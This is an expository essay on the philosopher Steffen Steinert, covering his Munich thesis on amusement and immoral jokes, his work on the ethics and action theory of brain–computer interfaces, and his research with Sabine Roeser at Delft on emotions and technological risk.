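# Steffen Steinert: career and work in the philosophy of technology

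## Doctoral training in Munich and early work on humour and robots

Steffen Steinert is a philosopher who writes about technology, emotions and values. He is an assistant professor at Delft University of Technology, according to *Steffen Steinert*, his profile at 4TU.Ethics and Technology, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities. Philosophers of technology study what technology is and how it shapes, and is shaped by, human action, knowledge and values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, most work in the discipline over the past century and a half has dealt with what technology means for society and culture, and less with technology itself. Steinert's doctorate was about jokes, but most of his work concerns technology's meaning for society and culture.

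Much of what Steinert wrote later depends on two terms from the philosophy of emotion, "particular object" and "formal object". An emotion is a mental state in which a person evaluates a target, usually with a feeling and a tendency to act. A walker who meets a growling dog is afraid of the dog, takes it to be dangerous, feels her heart race and wants to back away. The dog is the particular object of her fear. The formal object of fear is danger, the evaluative property that anyone who is afraid ascribes to the target. The formal object of anger is offensiveness, and that of sadness is loss. Philosophers use formal objects to distinguish types of emotion and to judge whether an emotion fits its target. Fear of a tiny, harmless dog, for example, does not fit. Steinert later applied this idea to people's emotions about technology.

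### The doctorate

Steinert took his doctorate at the Graduate School of Systemic Neurosciences of Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) Munich. He dated the thesis July 2017 and defended it on 11 December. Stephan Sellmaier of the philosophy faculty supervised it, and Stephan Hartmann was the second reviewer. The graduate school also lists Michael Öllinger, Dietmar Zaefferer and Markus Werner as supervisors. It is unclear where Steinert studied before Munich, as neither his LMU pages nor his profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives an earlier degree.

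*Amusement and Beyond* (Steinert 2017) collects seven papers in five chapters. Steinert wrote six of the papers alone, and four were published in journals. The papers on the formal object of amusement and on immoral jokes matter most for his later work on emotion, but they are not listed among the publications on his PhilPeople profile.

In the first two chapters, Steinert criticises incongruity theory, the most influential account of humour. Its supporters, who trace it back to Kant and Schopenhauer, hold that amusement requires a perceived mismatch between things. Steinert sees some merit in this view, but he objects that the theory tends to describe humour without explaining it, that daily life is full of incongruities nobody laughs at, and that writers use "incongruity" for too many different things. He also criticises other explanations for vagueness. In a short reply to James Spiegel,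 who had explained the funniness of flatulence by a "pleasant psychological shift", he objected that laughter cannot be the evidence for the shift if the shift is supposed to explain the laughter.

### Three arguments about amusement

A joke that Steinert borrows from the cognitive scientist Seana Coulson can illustrate all three of his main arguments. A customer asks a bartender for something cold and full of rum, and the bartender recommends his wife. The listener expects a drink, and the joke is incongruous because the wife fits only the wording of the order.

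Some philosophers, Michael Clark and Noël Carroll among them, have held that incongruity is to amusement what danger is to fear, in other words its formal object. Steinert's case against them runs as follows:

1. Amusement is an emotion.
2. The formal object of an emotion is an evaluative property.
3. Incongruity is not an evaluative property.
4. So incongruity is not the formal object of amusement.

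Steinert uses five conditions from Florian Cova and Julien Deonna for the first premise. All cases of an emotion must have a target, share a formal object, feel alike in a distinctive way, go with the same tendencies to act and serve the same general function. Amusement fits most of these conditions well, but fits the one about tendencies to act poorly. Fear makes people run, whereas someone who has just heard the bartender joke is not inclined to do much. Steinert answers that many positive emotions lack a clear tendency to act and may have other effects, such as a broader span of attention.

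The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Steinert supports with a test of what sounds odd. It is odd to say that Sancho Panza is cowardly but not bad in any way, because "cowardly" already contains a criticism. "Dangerous" and "offensive" also both describe and criticise. But it is not odd to say that the bartender's answer is incongruous with the order and that this is neither good nor bad. Someone who calls two things incongruous is reporting that they don't match in some respect, much as one might report that the first is bigger than the second.

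Steinert considers the objection that incongruity could be like sharpness. Sharpness is a plain physical property, yet it is always a virtue in a carving knife, because carving knives are a kind of thing with a built-in standard. He replies that he cannot think of any kind of thing that needs incongruity to be good of its kind. This seems too quick. Jokes are the obvious candidate, at least for an incongruity theorist, who will say that a joke without incongruity has failed as a joke. Pointing out that many incongruous jokes are bad does not help, since a sharp knife with a loose handle is bad too.

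His second argument is stronger because it works even if incongruity is evaluative. An emotion's formal object sets the standard for whether the emotion is correct, so fear is mistaken where there is no danger. If incongruity were the standard for amusement, telling people that their amusement was out of place would amount to telling them that there was no incongruity, which is not what anyone means. A listener who dislikes the bartender joke has usually understood it and could point to the clash between the drink and the wife. A feeble pun makes the same point without the complication that the listener's complaint may be moral, since a joke can be wrong to laugh at and still funny. The listener sees the pun's clash of meanings, but the pun is not funny.

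Steinert does not settle what the formal object of amusement is, if not incongruity. He notes in passing that Mikko Salmela has named "being funny", without argument. For Steinert, incongruity is one of the ordinary facts about a joke that can make it amusing, as the shark's teeth are among the facts that make it dangerous. He also accepts the awkward consequence that surprise loses its usual formal object, unexpectedness, which is no more evaluative than incongruity, since an unexpected visit can be welcome or dreadful. Steinert takes this as a reason to rethink surprise, but a defender of the older view could just as well use it to doubt the second premise.

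The bartender joke is also at the wife's expense, which raises the question of whether a moral flaw can make a joke funnier. Comic immoralism is the view that it sometimes can. Aaron Smuts had argued that its defenders must show that the amused person recognises the flaw, that the flaw helps to cause the amusement, and that the joke is itself immoral rather than merely mentioning something immoral. Smuts thought this could not be done, because a flaw that people recognise arouses moral disgust, which stops them from being amused.

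Steinert doubts that it always does. He cites a 2007 study by Hemenover and Schimmack, which found that disgusting scenes can leave people disgusted and amused at once, and adds that minor wrongs often disgust nobody. He also criticises arguments from his own side. Scott Woodcock had defended comic immoralism with the example of racists who enjoy a joke more because it offends outsiders. Steinert objects that these racists see no flaw in the joke. Ted Nannicelli had pointed to wrongs committed in making comedy, such as tricking people into looking ridiculous on camera, but Steinert replies that audiences seldom know about them.

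Steinert's own answer is that amusement is a compound state that includes pleasure. People sometimes enjoy a transgression because it is wrong. Augustine, for example, wrote that sin made the pears he stole in his youth sweet. If a wrong that one recognises can add to pleasure, it can also add to amusement. Steinert claims only that this happens sometimes, and he cites experiments by Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren which suggest that a violation amuses people when it is neither trivial nor grave.

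The last step of Steinert's argument is the weak one. He needs the thrill of transgression to be part of the amusement, not just to accompany it. A comfortable seat, for example, makes an evening of comedy more pleasant without making the jokes funnier. The example of the pears cannot show that the thrill is part of amusement, because it did not involve a joke. Steinert does argue that nobody is ever amused without pleasure, but this establishes only that some pleasure is part of amusement, not that any extra pleasure is.

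The third argument is about Bob, an imaginary man who is rarely amused and would like to train himself to be amused more often. In *Cultivate Your Funny Bone?*, the journal version of this chapter, Steinert (2018) argues that the attention such training requires would spoil Bob's amusement. Training, as opposed to mere drill, means gaining control, and people gain control by attending to things they had not noticed before. An archer improves, for example, by learning to check what her shoulder is doing, which a novice does not notice. Amusement, however, depends on something going unnoticed. Here Steinert relies on *Inside Jokes* (2011), in which Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams describe amusement as the mind's reward for catching a false assumption it had made without noticing. In the bartender joke, the assumption is that the recommendation will be a drink. A listener who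 attends to that assumption in time sees the punchline coming and does not laugh.

This is neat, but the archer and the listener overlook different sorts of thing. The archer overlooks part of her own technique and can correct it before the next shot, whereas the listener overlooks part of one particular joke and will overlook something else in the next. Steinert partly foresees this. He thinks that someone who studies a type of joke will start to anticipate the punchlines, as seasoned viewers of horror films anticipate the shocks. That shows that practice can dull amusement, but not that it can never sharpen it. Steinert's conclusion is also narrower than it first sounds, since he denies only that being amused involves a skill to practise. He allows that drill may help, that people who know more will find more to be amused by, and that someone who holds a norm less tightly may laugh more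 easily when a joke breaks it.

### What brain science can refute

Steinert used a good deal of laboratory evidence in these arguments, and in a paper with his Munich colleague Joachim Lipski he asked when such evidence can overturn a philosophical theory. They criticised Joseph Palencik, who had argued in 2007 that amusement is an emotion because it resembles other emotions in the brain, and that neuroscience had discredited the sharp line between reason and emotion on which his opponents relied. Steinert and Lipski agree that amusement is an emotion but reject Palencik's argument for that conclusion.

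They argue that scientific evidence can refute a theory only if the theory has an "ontological commitment" to something scientists can investigate, such as a causal process or a structure in the brain. The commitment may be explicit, as when Descartes claimed that soul and body interact in the pineal gland. On his account, a person without the gland should be unable to speak meaningfully, but doctors have described a girl born without one who had no language problems. The commitment may also be implied by what a theorist says. Freud held that jokes release pent-up hostile impulses, so hostile humour should make people less aggressive, but studies have found that it is associated with greater aggression.

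The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought laughter and emotion incompatible, but he made no such claim about the brain, so showing that reason and emotion share neural mechanisms does not affect his position. The case of John Morreall, Palencik's other opponent, is less clear, as the two concede. Morreall wrote that emotions are centred in the limbic system and humour in the cerebral cortex, and that part of his account is open to refutation. The two also recognise a drawback of their own criterion, which is that a philosopher could protect a theory by never committing it to anything testable, but would then move further from the sciences.

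### From the comic to machines

Bergson features more in the thesis paper that connects humour and technology, published in *AI & Society* in 2017. In his book on laughter, Bergson proposed that people become comic when they act like machines, with "the mechanical encrusted on the living". A man who trips in the street is funny because his body carried on stiffly when it should have adapted. For Bergson, laughter is a mild social punishment that brings the rigid person back into line.

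Bergson wrote little about technology itself, and Steinert admits that applying his account to it takes some interpretative flexibility. Steinert argues that devices meant to make people more adaptable can make them more rigid. Pedestrians walk into one another while texting, and drivers have followed their navigation systems into lakes. He then extends the point to whole societies, which can become rigid by seeking technical fixes for problems, such as climate change, that have no straightforward technical solution. The comic has less to do with the argument as it moves from individuals to societies. Even for individuals, studies of distraction and navigation would be just as worrying if nobody had ever laughed at a texting pedestrian. But Bergson does give a reason to treat laughter at people and their gadgets as a sign that something has gone wrong.

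Steinert was interested in machines before he wrote his thesis. His publication list at LMU's Center for Neurophilosophy and Ethics of Neurosciences begins in 2009 with reviews of *Moral Machines*, a book about teaching robots right from wrong, and of a German volume on the ethics of neurotechnology. Two papers on interfaces and visualisation followed in 2010. "The Five Robots" (2014) proposed a taxonomy for roboethics, the ethics of robots, and "Art. Brought to you by Creative Machines" (2017) discussed art made by machines. Both papers deal with machines from before chatbots and image generators came into everyday use.

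In his 2016 paper on extension theory, Steinert asked the more general question of what it means to say that technology extends human beings. According to his abstract on PhilPeople, he distinguished four influential answers: technology extends the human organism, the lived body and the senses, people's intentions and desires, or their faculties and capabilities. A blind person's cane can illustrate the difference. It could be seen as an addition to her organism, like a longer arm, or as an extension of her body as she experiences it, because she feels the kerb at the tip of the cane and not in her palm. It could also be seen as her intention to cross the road in material form, or simply as an increase in what she can do. Steinert found advantages and shortcomings in each position.

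## Research on the ethics of brain–computer interfaces

As a researcher in INTERFACES, an international project on the ethical, legal and social aspects of brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), Steinert worked on the problem of whether people are doing something when they use a BCI. A person can move a device with a BCI while her body stays still, so it is less obvious that she is doing anything than when a blind person moves her cane by hand.

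According to ERA-LEARN's *Intelligent Neuro-Technologies Restoring Functions of Action and Communication*, LMU Munich coordinated the project from 1 May 2016 to 30 April 2019 with partners in Hamburg, Montreal and Granada. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research and national agencies in Canada and Spain funded the project, which grew out of a call by ERA-NET NEURON, a European network for funding neuroscience. Orsolya Friedrich of LMU's Institute of Ethics, History and Theory of Medicine was the coordinator, and LMU Munich's *International Transdisciplinary Project INTERFACES* (2016) names her colleague Ralf Jox alongside her. Christoph Bublitz of Hamburg's law faculty worked on the legal questions, and Eric Racine's group in Montreal surveyed health professionals and the public.

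Steinert did conceptual work on the project. According to LMU Munich's *Archive* of project news, he led a discussion of agency, responsibility and law with Friedrich and Bublitz in Granada in May 2017, and gave a talk on BCIs and action theory in Belgrade that August. The project's website gives no start or end date for his post.

### Acting without moving

A BCI picks up brain activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it. A computer amplifies and digitises the signal, looks for a known pattern and converts it into a command for a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm. BCIs differ in what the user has to do. With an active BCI, she performs a mental task, such as imagining that she is moving her right hand. With a reactive BCI, she attends to one of several flashing letters, and the device detects her brain's response about 300 milliseconds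 after that letter flashes. A passive BCI monitors her for states such as drowsiness without requiring her to do anything.

*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) is about which events produced through a brain–computer interface (BCI) count as actions. For example, a paralysed woman who wants a drink might imagine moving her hand, so that the BCI recognises the pattern and a robotic arm brings her a cup. The paper tests such events against the user's experience, philosophical theories of action and the law. It appeared in a journal issue in 2019 and lists both Delft and LMU as Steinert's affiliations.

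She may well feel that she moved the arm, but this feeling is unreliable. In one experiment, participants felt in control of a virtual hand that their brain signals were not moving. In another, participants had a weaker sense of agency when researchers delayed the visual feedback. So if the arm responds slowly, the woman might feel that she had not acted when she had. Steinert and colleagues suspected that such errors are more common with BCIs than with ordinary movement, though they wanted more data.

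Philosophers have a more definite answer. On the standard theory, an event is an action if the agent's intentions cause it in the right way. The woman intends to fetch the cup, knows that imagining the movement will make the arm fetch it, and imagines it for that reason, so the arm's movement is her action. It is unusual only in that she moves the arm by first imagining the movement, whereas people normally just reach. If a passive BCI dimmed her lights because it had detected that she was tired, that would not be her action, because she did not intend it.

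The phrase "in the right way" addresses a well-known problem. A man intends to shoot a sheriff, the intention makes him so nervous that his finger cramps, and the gun goes off. His intention caused the shot, but he had no control over it. Steinert and colleagues therefore distinguish between control over starting a movement, control over steering it and the power to stop it, and suggest that an action requires starting or steering. The woman starts the movement. Whether she also steers it depends on the design, since some devices need a command for every turn and others, like an autopilot, need only the goal.

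An arm that learns the woman's habits and moves before she gives any command is a harder case. Engineers want such devices because giving constant commands is tiring. But if she could only stop the arm, its movements would not be her actions on this account, so a more helpful device might leave her performing fewer actions of her own.

That conclusion fits poorly with another of the paper's examples, a man who drives from Paris to Rome. He brakes and changes gear without thinking, yet Steinert and colleagues say it would be strange to deny that the drive is an action. If the woman decides to have breakfast and the arm anticipates each movement, having breakfast seems to be her action for the same reason, even if the individual movements are not.

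The paper also makes an argument about free will. Benjamin Libet's experiments in the 1980s led some people to conclude that unconscious brain processes start a movement before the person consciously decides to make it. Steinert and colleagues reply that such processes cannot start a robotic arm, because an active BCI bypasses the muscles and responds only to a deliberate mental act. But this assumes that the device can distinguish a deliberate mental act from an unconscious process. The paper describes research on BCIs that decode the early signs of an intended movement, and such a device might respond to the kind of process Libet measured.

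### What the law would have to change

Criminal law fits the case worst. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, defines an act as "a bodily movement", and German legal scholars require a bodily movement controlled by the will. If the woman deliberately hit a visitor with the robotic arm, there would be no act to punish under a literal reading of the law. Steinert and colleagues think this would be unfair to the visitor and would give legislators a strong reason to ban BCIs. A court might stretch "bodily movement" to cover a prosthesis attached to her body, but could hardly stretch it to cover a machine across the room. The pilot of a distant drone is not a precedent, because he moves his hand to operate a joystick.

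Steinert and colleagues propose that the law should also recognise mental acts that produce an effect in the external world. This would restrict freedom of thought, since the law has so far left people free to think what they like. In their own example, someone has sexual thoughts about another person, who knows of them and is distressed. If the distress was foreseeable, the thinking might be an offence under the new definition. They answer that people should be liable only for mental acts they can sufficiently control, but that does not exclude the example, because people can dwell on a thought deliberately. Counting only effects produced through a device would help more, but regular BCI users would still have to watch their own minds in a way that nobody else does.

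Later writers disagreed about whether these events are actions at all. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu also held that the law should broaden its definition of action and treat BCI-mediated action, on the whole, as conventional action, though they thought it significantly different in some respects. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues instead that what people do with present BCIs fails the conditions for intentional physical action on both causal and non-causal theories. Part of the disagreement is over whether action requires bodily movement. The 2020 paper takes the causal theory to say that physical actions are bodily movements related to a person's intentions, whereas Steinert and colleagues had argued that a causal theorist need not require bodily movement, because an event's cause is what makes it an action. Their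 reading of the theory seems better, but it does not show that present devices give users enough control. Drosselmeier's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Philosophy of Mind and Action* (2025) continues the debate at book length, using BCIs to examine agency and how the mind can have physical effects.

### Autonomy

*An Analysis of the Impact of Brain-Computer Interfaces on Autonomy*, by Friedrich, Racine, Steinert, Jox and colleagues (2018), identifies three abilities that many theories of autonomy require and examines how BCIs affect each. When a BCI lets a woman fetch her own cup, she becomes more independent, and most people would say more autonomous. Friedrich and colleagues thought this true but incomplete.

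One ability that a passive BCI could help or hinder is using information to form reasons. The device might show someone that her mood drops whenever she writes to a certain friend, and she might then reconsider the friendship. It could also narrow her choices. If it offered her only websites that suited her present mood, based on what she had looked at in similar moods before, it would limit her to her past preferences without her knowing what she had missed.

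Autonomy also requires control, or the ability to carry out what one intends. BCIs can restore this to people who have lost movement or speech. They may also protect an intention from passing impulses, because once the user has given the command, the machine carries it out. But impulses are sometimes right, as in the paper's example of a man who swings his prosthesis at a thief and then recognises someone he loves. With his own arm he might hold back the blow, whereas with a BCI he has to stop or change his brain activity deliberately, and may be too late.

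The third ability is to act on one's intentions among particular people and circumstances. A BCI can help greatly with this by letting a paralysed person communicate again. According to the paper, the danger is manipulation that the user cannot detect. She can ask a friend why he suggested something and judge his answer from long experience of other people, but she cannot question a learning algorithm this way.

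The division is useful because it shows that a single feature, such as letting the machine take over after the user gives a command, can strengthen and weaken autonomy at the same time. The paper leaves open how to weigh the gain against the loss, noting that some patients may want to give up a little autonomy for other goods. Several of its examples also depend on a BCI that detects moods the user has missed, which the paper acknowledges is speculative.

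### Wired emotions

In *Wired Emotions*, Steinert and Friedrich (2019) examine the ethics of affective brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which detect, influence or stimulate emotions and moods. Moods are more diffuse and longer-lasting than emotions and have no particular object. Some of the ethical problems are common to all BCIs, such as infection from implants, the security of brain data and the difficulty of informed consent. Steinert and Friedrich concentrate on the problems that arise from monitoring, influencing and directly stimulating emotions, and they treat each of these separately.

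Their examples of monitoring include Neurocam, a wearable camera from the Japanese company Neurowear that takes a picture whenever its wearer is emotionally engaged. Monitoring threatens mental privacy because it can reveal states a person would rather keep to herself. Employers already used badges that monitor speech, and an affective BCI could give them a more precise record. Designers might also build in stereotypes about how women or old people feel, and people might face pressure to make their emotions match what others consider normal.

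Steinert and Friedrich also worry about alienation. Neurocam's wearer does not have to notice that she is moved or consider whether the moment deserves a picture, and they regard this sort of reflection as crucial to being a moral agent. A camera is a weak example, since little of moral importance depends on a snapshot. The worry would be more serious if people relied on a device to tell them when they were angry and what to do about it. But monitoring can also make people more attentive to their emotions, and Steinert and Friedrich acknowledge that feedback from the brain has helped people to regulate them. Monitoring could also allow patients with severe paralysis to express emotions they find hard to show.

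Influencing, in the paper's sense, works from outside the brain. Ian Daly and colleagues built a system that detected a person's emotional state and played music to change it, for example from excited to calm. Because emotions shape decisions, a company or government could use the same method to steer what people buy or how they vote. Steinert and Friedrich connect this with mental integrity, a person's control over her own mental states and brain data. They do not condemn all such influence. For example, a device could learn which mood a patient tends to be in when she takes her medicine, and remind her when she is in that mood.

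A subtler concern is responsibility. On one view, people can be responsible for their emotions because they can regulate them. If an angry man's apartment dims its lights and he calms down, it is unclear how much of the calming was his doing. But people have always calmed themselves with walks or music, and nobody credits the music. His responsibility probably depends on whether he chose the arrangement and could switch it off, much as with the robotic arm.

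Steinert and Friedrich describe an "emotional prosthesis", an implant that would read a patient's emotional state and directly stimulate her brain in response, perhaps to ease traumatic memories. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, can already produce fear or happiness. In interviews, participants in trials of deep brain stimulation worried that it might give them inauthentic emotions. Steinert and Friedrich add that emotions help form the memories on which a person's sense of self depends. Armies might also use the technology to dampen soldiers' fear or remorse, which would make it harder to say who was responsible for what the soldiers did.

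They compare some stimulated emotions to the fear of tiny dogs in people who know that the dogs are harmless. Such conflicts between emotion and judgement are common and merely confusing, but not knowing whether a fear is one's own or comes from the implant could be very disturbing. The comparison can be taken further than it is in the paper. Someone who fears a tiny dog is afraid of something, so others can tell her that the fear does not fit. Stimulating the amygdala may produce fear of nothing in particular, which would leave no object to check the fear against. By the paper's definitions, such fear looks more like a mood than an emotion.

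Steinert and Friedrich consider direct stimulation the most troubling in general, because it intervenes more deeply and may have irreversible effects. They consider medicine and research the least troubling settings, because of their rules on harm and consent. These two judgements can conflict, since an implant for trauma is invasive but comes with doctors and consent forms, while a headset that picks advertisements to match its wearer's mood is non-invasive but may come with neither. The second judgement seems the more useful guide to policy, and it fits Steinert and Friedrich's closing demand that users should be able to understand what a device does to them. Steinert and Friedrich doubt that technology companies will make this a priority.

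They acknowledged that some of their applications were "to a certain extent speculative" and that affective BCIs did not yet work smoothly in most real settings. They still expected these uses to become possible "sooner or later", and argued that ethical reflection is of little use once a technology is too far along. Early reflection is reasonable for consent and privacy, which matter even if a device reads emotions badly. The fear of precise emotional manipulation depends much more on how accurate the devices become.

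According to heise online's *Brain-Computer Interface*, paralysed patients were operating virtual keyboards with BCIs as of March 2026, while the law and ethics of the technology remained largely unsettled. These patients send commands on purpose, so their success is poor evidence that BCIs can detect emotions. Mental integrity has nevertheless become a policy concern. In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026), Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues complained that the EU was funding medical research on BCIs with little regard for their ethical implications. In 2025 Bublitz and five co-authors had gone further, calling for a moratorium on implants for non-medical use until their effects on the mind are properly understood. The abstract on PhilPeople also proposes a compulsory "Mental Impact Assessment", which would test neurotechnologies for mental harm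 under realistic conditions. The moratorium would stop a recreational version of the emotional prosthesis, but not a camera like Neurocam, which needs no implant.

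## Joining Delft and working with Sabine Roeser on emotions

Steinert had moved to Delft as a postdoctoral researcher by 2018, the year of his paper on brain-computer interfaces and action. He wrote a draft about emotions with Sabine Roeser, a professor of ethics and head of Delft's Ethics and Philosophy of Technology Section, and colleagues commented on it at the section's 2018 research day.

His first known project there was "Developing socially responsible innovations: The role of values and moral emotions". Linda Steg, an environmental psychologist at Groningen, was the main applicant and Roeser was co-applicant, according to the University of Groningen's *Members of research team*. The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded it under its programme for responsible innovation, an approach that brings ethical and social concerns into technology development from early on. The project had begun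 on 1 July 2015 and was due to run until the end of 2020.

According to the University of Groningen, the team combined ethical reflection with psychological research to produce guidelines for innovations that would be both acceptable to the public and ethically justifiable. In *Passion for the Art of Morally Responsible Technology Development*, Roeser and Steinert (2019) distinguish acceptance, which is whether people in fact go along with a technology, from acceptability, which depends on the reasons for and against it. The team's two goals can conflict because people may accept a technology they should reject, or reject one that is morally fine. Psychologists can measure acceptance, but judging acceptability takes ethical argument.

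The University of Groningen's *Project meeting, June 27 2019, Royal HaskoningDHV office, Amersfoort* (2019) suggests how the team divided the work. Nadja Contzen summarised the Groningen experiments and reported on a cross-cultural study of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Steinert presented the philosophical work on the "blind spots and dark sides" of emotions. Discussion with the project's private partners showed that they needed simpler, more practical advice, so the team planned a toolkit. At a workshop on the toolkit in January 2020, participants asked how to find out what the public values and how to get people in business to open up about their emotions (University of Groningen, 2020).

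### Roeser's position and the article on art

Roeser holds that emotions can reveal moral aspects of technological risk that a purely quantitative assessment misses. A cost-benefit analysis of a nuclear plant, for example, usually leaves out whether the people who bear the risk agreed to it or share in the benefits. Someone who is indignant about the plant may have noticed what the analysis left out. In her 2018 book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser argues that moral emotions help people to judge justice, fairness and autonomy. She rejects the common view that emotions are gut reactions that slower reasoning has to correct. In *Emotions, Ethics, and Risky Technologies* (2024), she warns policy makers against relying on numbers alone (the "technocratic pitfall") and against using supposedly irrational emotions to win support for a technology (the "populist pitfall"). She accepts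 that emotions can be wrong and that people must check them against facts, logic and the views of others.

This is a stronger claim than the psychologists needed. They only had to show that emotions indicate what people value, whereas Roeser thinks emotions can give people insight into what is right, regardless of what anyone believes. Much of what she wrote with Steinert relies on the weaker claim and calls emotions a "gateway" to people's values.

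Emotions can be biased, and people find it hard to see beyond the outlook they grew up with. In the 2019 article, Roeser and Steinert also suggest that "techno-art" can help by appealing to imagination and compassion. By this they mean visual art and literature that engage with the promises and risks of technology and are meant to make the audience think critically about it. Their examples include *Frankenstein*; *The Circle*, Dave Eggers's novel about social media; and Patricia Piccinini's cute but disturbing sculptures of human-animal hybrids. They suggest that disgust at such a sculpture might be a sign that the moral status of these hybrids is unclear.

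Roeser and Steinert offer little evidence that art improves public debate. They cite Catherine Mobley and colleagues, who studied how environmental literature influences environmentally responsible behaviour, but people who choose such books may already care about the environment. Roeser and Steinert concede that techno-art can also reinforce prejudice, and that audiences have to make an effort with it.

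They also describe a dilemma for artists, who need independence to be critical but may have to work with a technology's developers to influence how it develops. William Verstraeten, another of their examples, designed the bright orange exterior of the Dutch nuclear waste facility. The work may make visitors think about nuclear waste, but it also makes the operator's building more attractive. Roeser and Steinert propose "artistic parallel research", in which artists work alongside engineers in the laboratory and ethicists help them to stay critical. But ethicists already work with engineers in this way, and they too can lose their critical distance.

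### The blind spots

In *Emotions, values and technology*, Steinert and Roeser (2020) accept that emotions belong in decisions about technology and ask what people who share this view have overlooked. They first draw a general distinction between fitting and appropriate emotions, then discuss four neglected features of emotions.

A hydrogen filling station can illustrate all of these, though the example is not theirs. Nicole Huijts, a former member of the project team, studied anger, fear, joy and pride about the first such station in the Netherlands. Suppose a town plans to build one and a woman who lives nearby is afraid it will explode.

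The woman's fear is fitting only if the station is dangerous. Appropriateness depends on social norms about who should feel or show what, and when. Her neighbours may think it inappropriate to panic at a council meeting, but her fear could still be fitting. Steinert and Roeser illustrate the difference with amusement, the subject of Steinert's thesis. Laughing at a joke can be morally inappropriate even if the joke is funny. They add that an emotion that breaks social norms can lead people to question those norms, as with recent defences of women's rage.

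Researchers should therefore find out what an emotion is about before they dismiss it. People may react to the technology itself, to its use or to the way the authorities introduce it. If the council chose the site without consulting anyone, the woman's anger at the council may be fitting even though her fear of an explosion is not.

Steinert and Roeser also warn against calling an emotion unfitting too quickly, because the emotion may be a response to something other than measurable risk. This is good advice, but a fear can still be unfitting. An unfair decision gives the woman a reason to be angry, but it makes her fear fitting only if it also threatens something she cares about. If her fear is unfitting, it may still show that she values safety, but it does not show that the station is unsafe.

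Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists even though it conflicts with the person's own judgment. The woman might read the safety report, believe it and still be afraid. Steinert and Roeser say that her judgment may be correct and her emotion mistaken, that the reverse may be true, or that each may be correct about a different aspect of the station. They recommend that interviewers ask about such conflicts and that neither the emotion nor the judgment automatically take priority. They also warn that a recalcitrant emotion can distort a survey, because fear may lead people to give answers that do not match their beliefs.

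The third possibility differs from the other two because her belief and her emotion do not conflict. She believes that the station is safe, and she is angry about how the council decided. Asking what the emotion is about would therefore show that some cases that look like recalcitrance are not. The difficult cases are those in which she fears exactly what she believes will not happen.

People are also poor at predicting their own feelings, a task psychologists call affective forecasting. They misjudge how happy they will be with a dormitory or how unhappy a pregnancy test will make them, and they underestimate how quickly they will recover from bad events. This matters for new technologies because nobody has lived with them yet. The woman may expect years of dread and find after a few months that she hardly notices the station. Steinert and Roeser suggest that researchers frame future scenarios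 carefully and ask participants to write down the emotions they expect to have and then reflect on them.

A developer could misuse this finding by telling residents that they will get used to the station. They may, but people also get used to things that are unfair or dangerous, so a mistaken forecast does not show that their objection is mistaken. Most of the evidence comes from outside technology, and Steinert and Roeser admit that some of it, such as gambling experiments, may not transfer easily.

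Mixed emotions are another neglected feature. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the research, but some studies suggest that people can be happy and sad at once, for example when they listen to certain music. The woman may be proud that her town is trying cleaner fuel and still be afraid of the station. Steinert and Roeser hold that neither emotion need be unfitting, since the mix may reflect a conflict between two things she values. They recommend emotion diaries kept over a longer period, and focus groups whose moderators listen for ambivalence. An ordinary survey could easily miss it, because if the woman had to rate the station on a single scale from bad to good, she might choose the middle and look indifferent.

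The last blind spot concerns collective emotions. An emotion is collective if the members of a group all have it and know that the others have it too. If the woman's neighbours discover that they are all angry, they may form a protest group, and their anger may then help to hold it together. Steinert and Roeser take two conditions for fittingness from the philosopher Mikko Salmela. The emotion must respond to a concern that the members share, and the group's beliefs and goals must be coherent and not depend on ignoring available evidence. A racist group's contempt for immigrants meets the first condition but fails the second.

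Steinert and Roeser concede in a note that someone can meet Salmela's conditions for rationality and still be a racist. For the filling station, the conditions at least raise the useful question of whether the protesters would change their minds if independent tests showed that it was safe.

Steinert and Roeser want researchers to study how emotions spread through discussions and to help groups reflect on this. They hope this will keep conflicts from escalating as the one over Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, did. They mention the view that social conflict can be valuable but give it little weight, which fits poorly with the rest of the article. If neighbours are angry because the council ignored them, calming them down without changing the decision would be close to the populist pitfall that Roeser warns against. Steinert and Roeser also did not test their recommendations.

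### Steinert's criticisms and Roeser's replies

In a 2020 symposium on Roeser's book *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Steinert called the book an important corrective to the view that emotions merely distort judgments of risk, but he also raised several objections. Roeser answered him and two other critics in a 2020 paper with the same main title.

One objection was about ethical intuitionism, the theory of moral knowledge behind the book. It holds that people know some moral truths directly, without deriving them from others. The book compares ethical intuitions to mathematical axioms, which can be justified even though no further argument for them is possible. Steinert objected that Roeser treats intuitions and basic moral beliefs as the same thing. In his view, an axiom is like a basic belief, such as that cruelty is wrong, and an intuition is part of the evidence for it. If the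 intuition were itself the axiom, the evidence for it would have to be another intuition. Mathematicians can also defend an axiom by showing how much it explains, and a moral belief may likewise gain support by fitting with others.

Roeser replied that the comparison with axioms belongs to an older, rationalist form of intuitionism. In her own version, she compares moral emotions with perception. She confirmed that she identifies basic moral beliefs with intuitions, and said Steinert's distinction was unclear to her.

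The comparison with perception does not remove the difficulty, because people do not always believe what they perceive. A stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight. The recalcitrant emotions in the joint article are similar, since the woman still fears the station after concluding that it is safe. If her fear were simply a belief, she would be contradicting herself. Steinert's distinction avoids this contradiction by treating her fear as evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

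He also asked whether all ethical intuitions are emotional. If some are not, Roeser needs to explain why emotions deserve a special role. The comparison with mathematics even suggests that there is only one kind of intuition, which is rational and unemotional. Roeser replied that purely rational intuitions may exist but that ethical intuitions are typically emotions. She was not worried that having two kinds would make her theory less simple, because "reality is messy and complex". She added that general moral beliefs grow out of concrete experiences, which tend to be emotional. Steinert had also asked which kind of intuition gives better access to moral values, but she did not compare the two directly.

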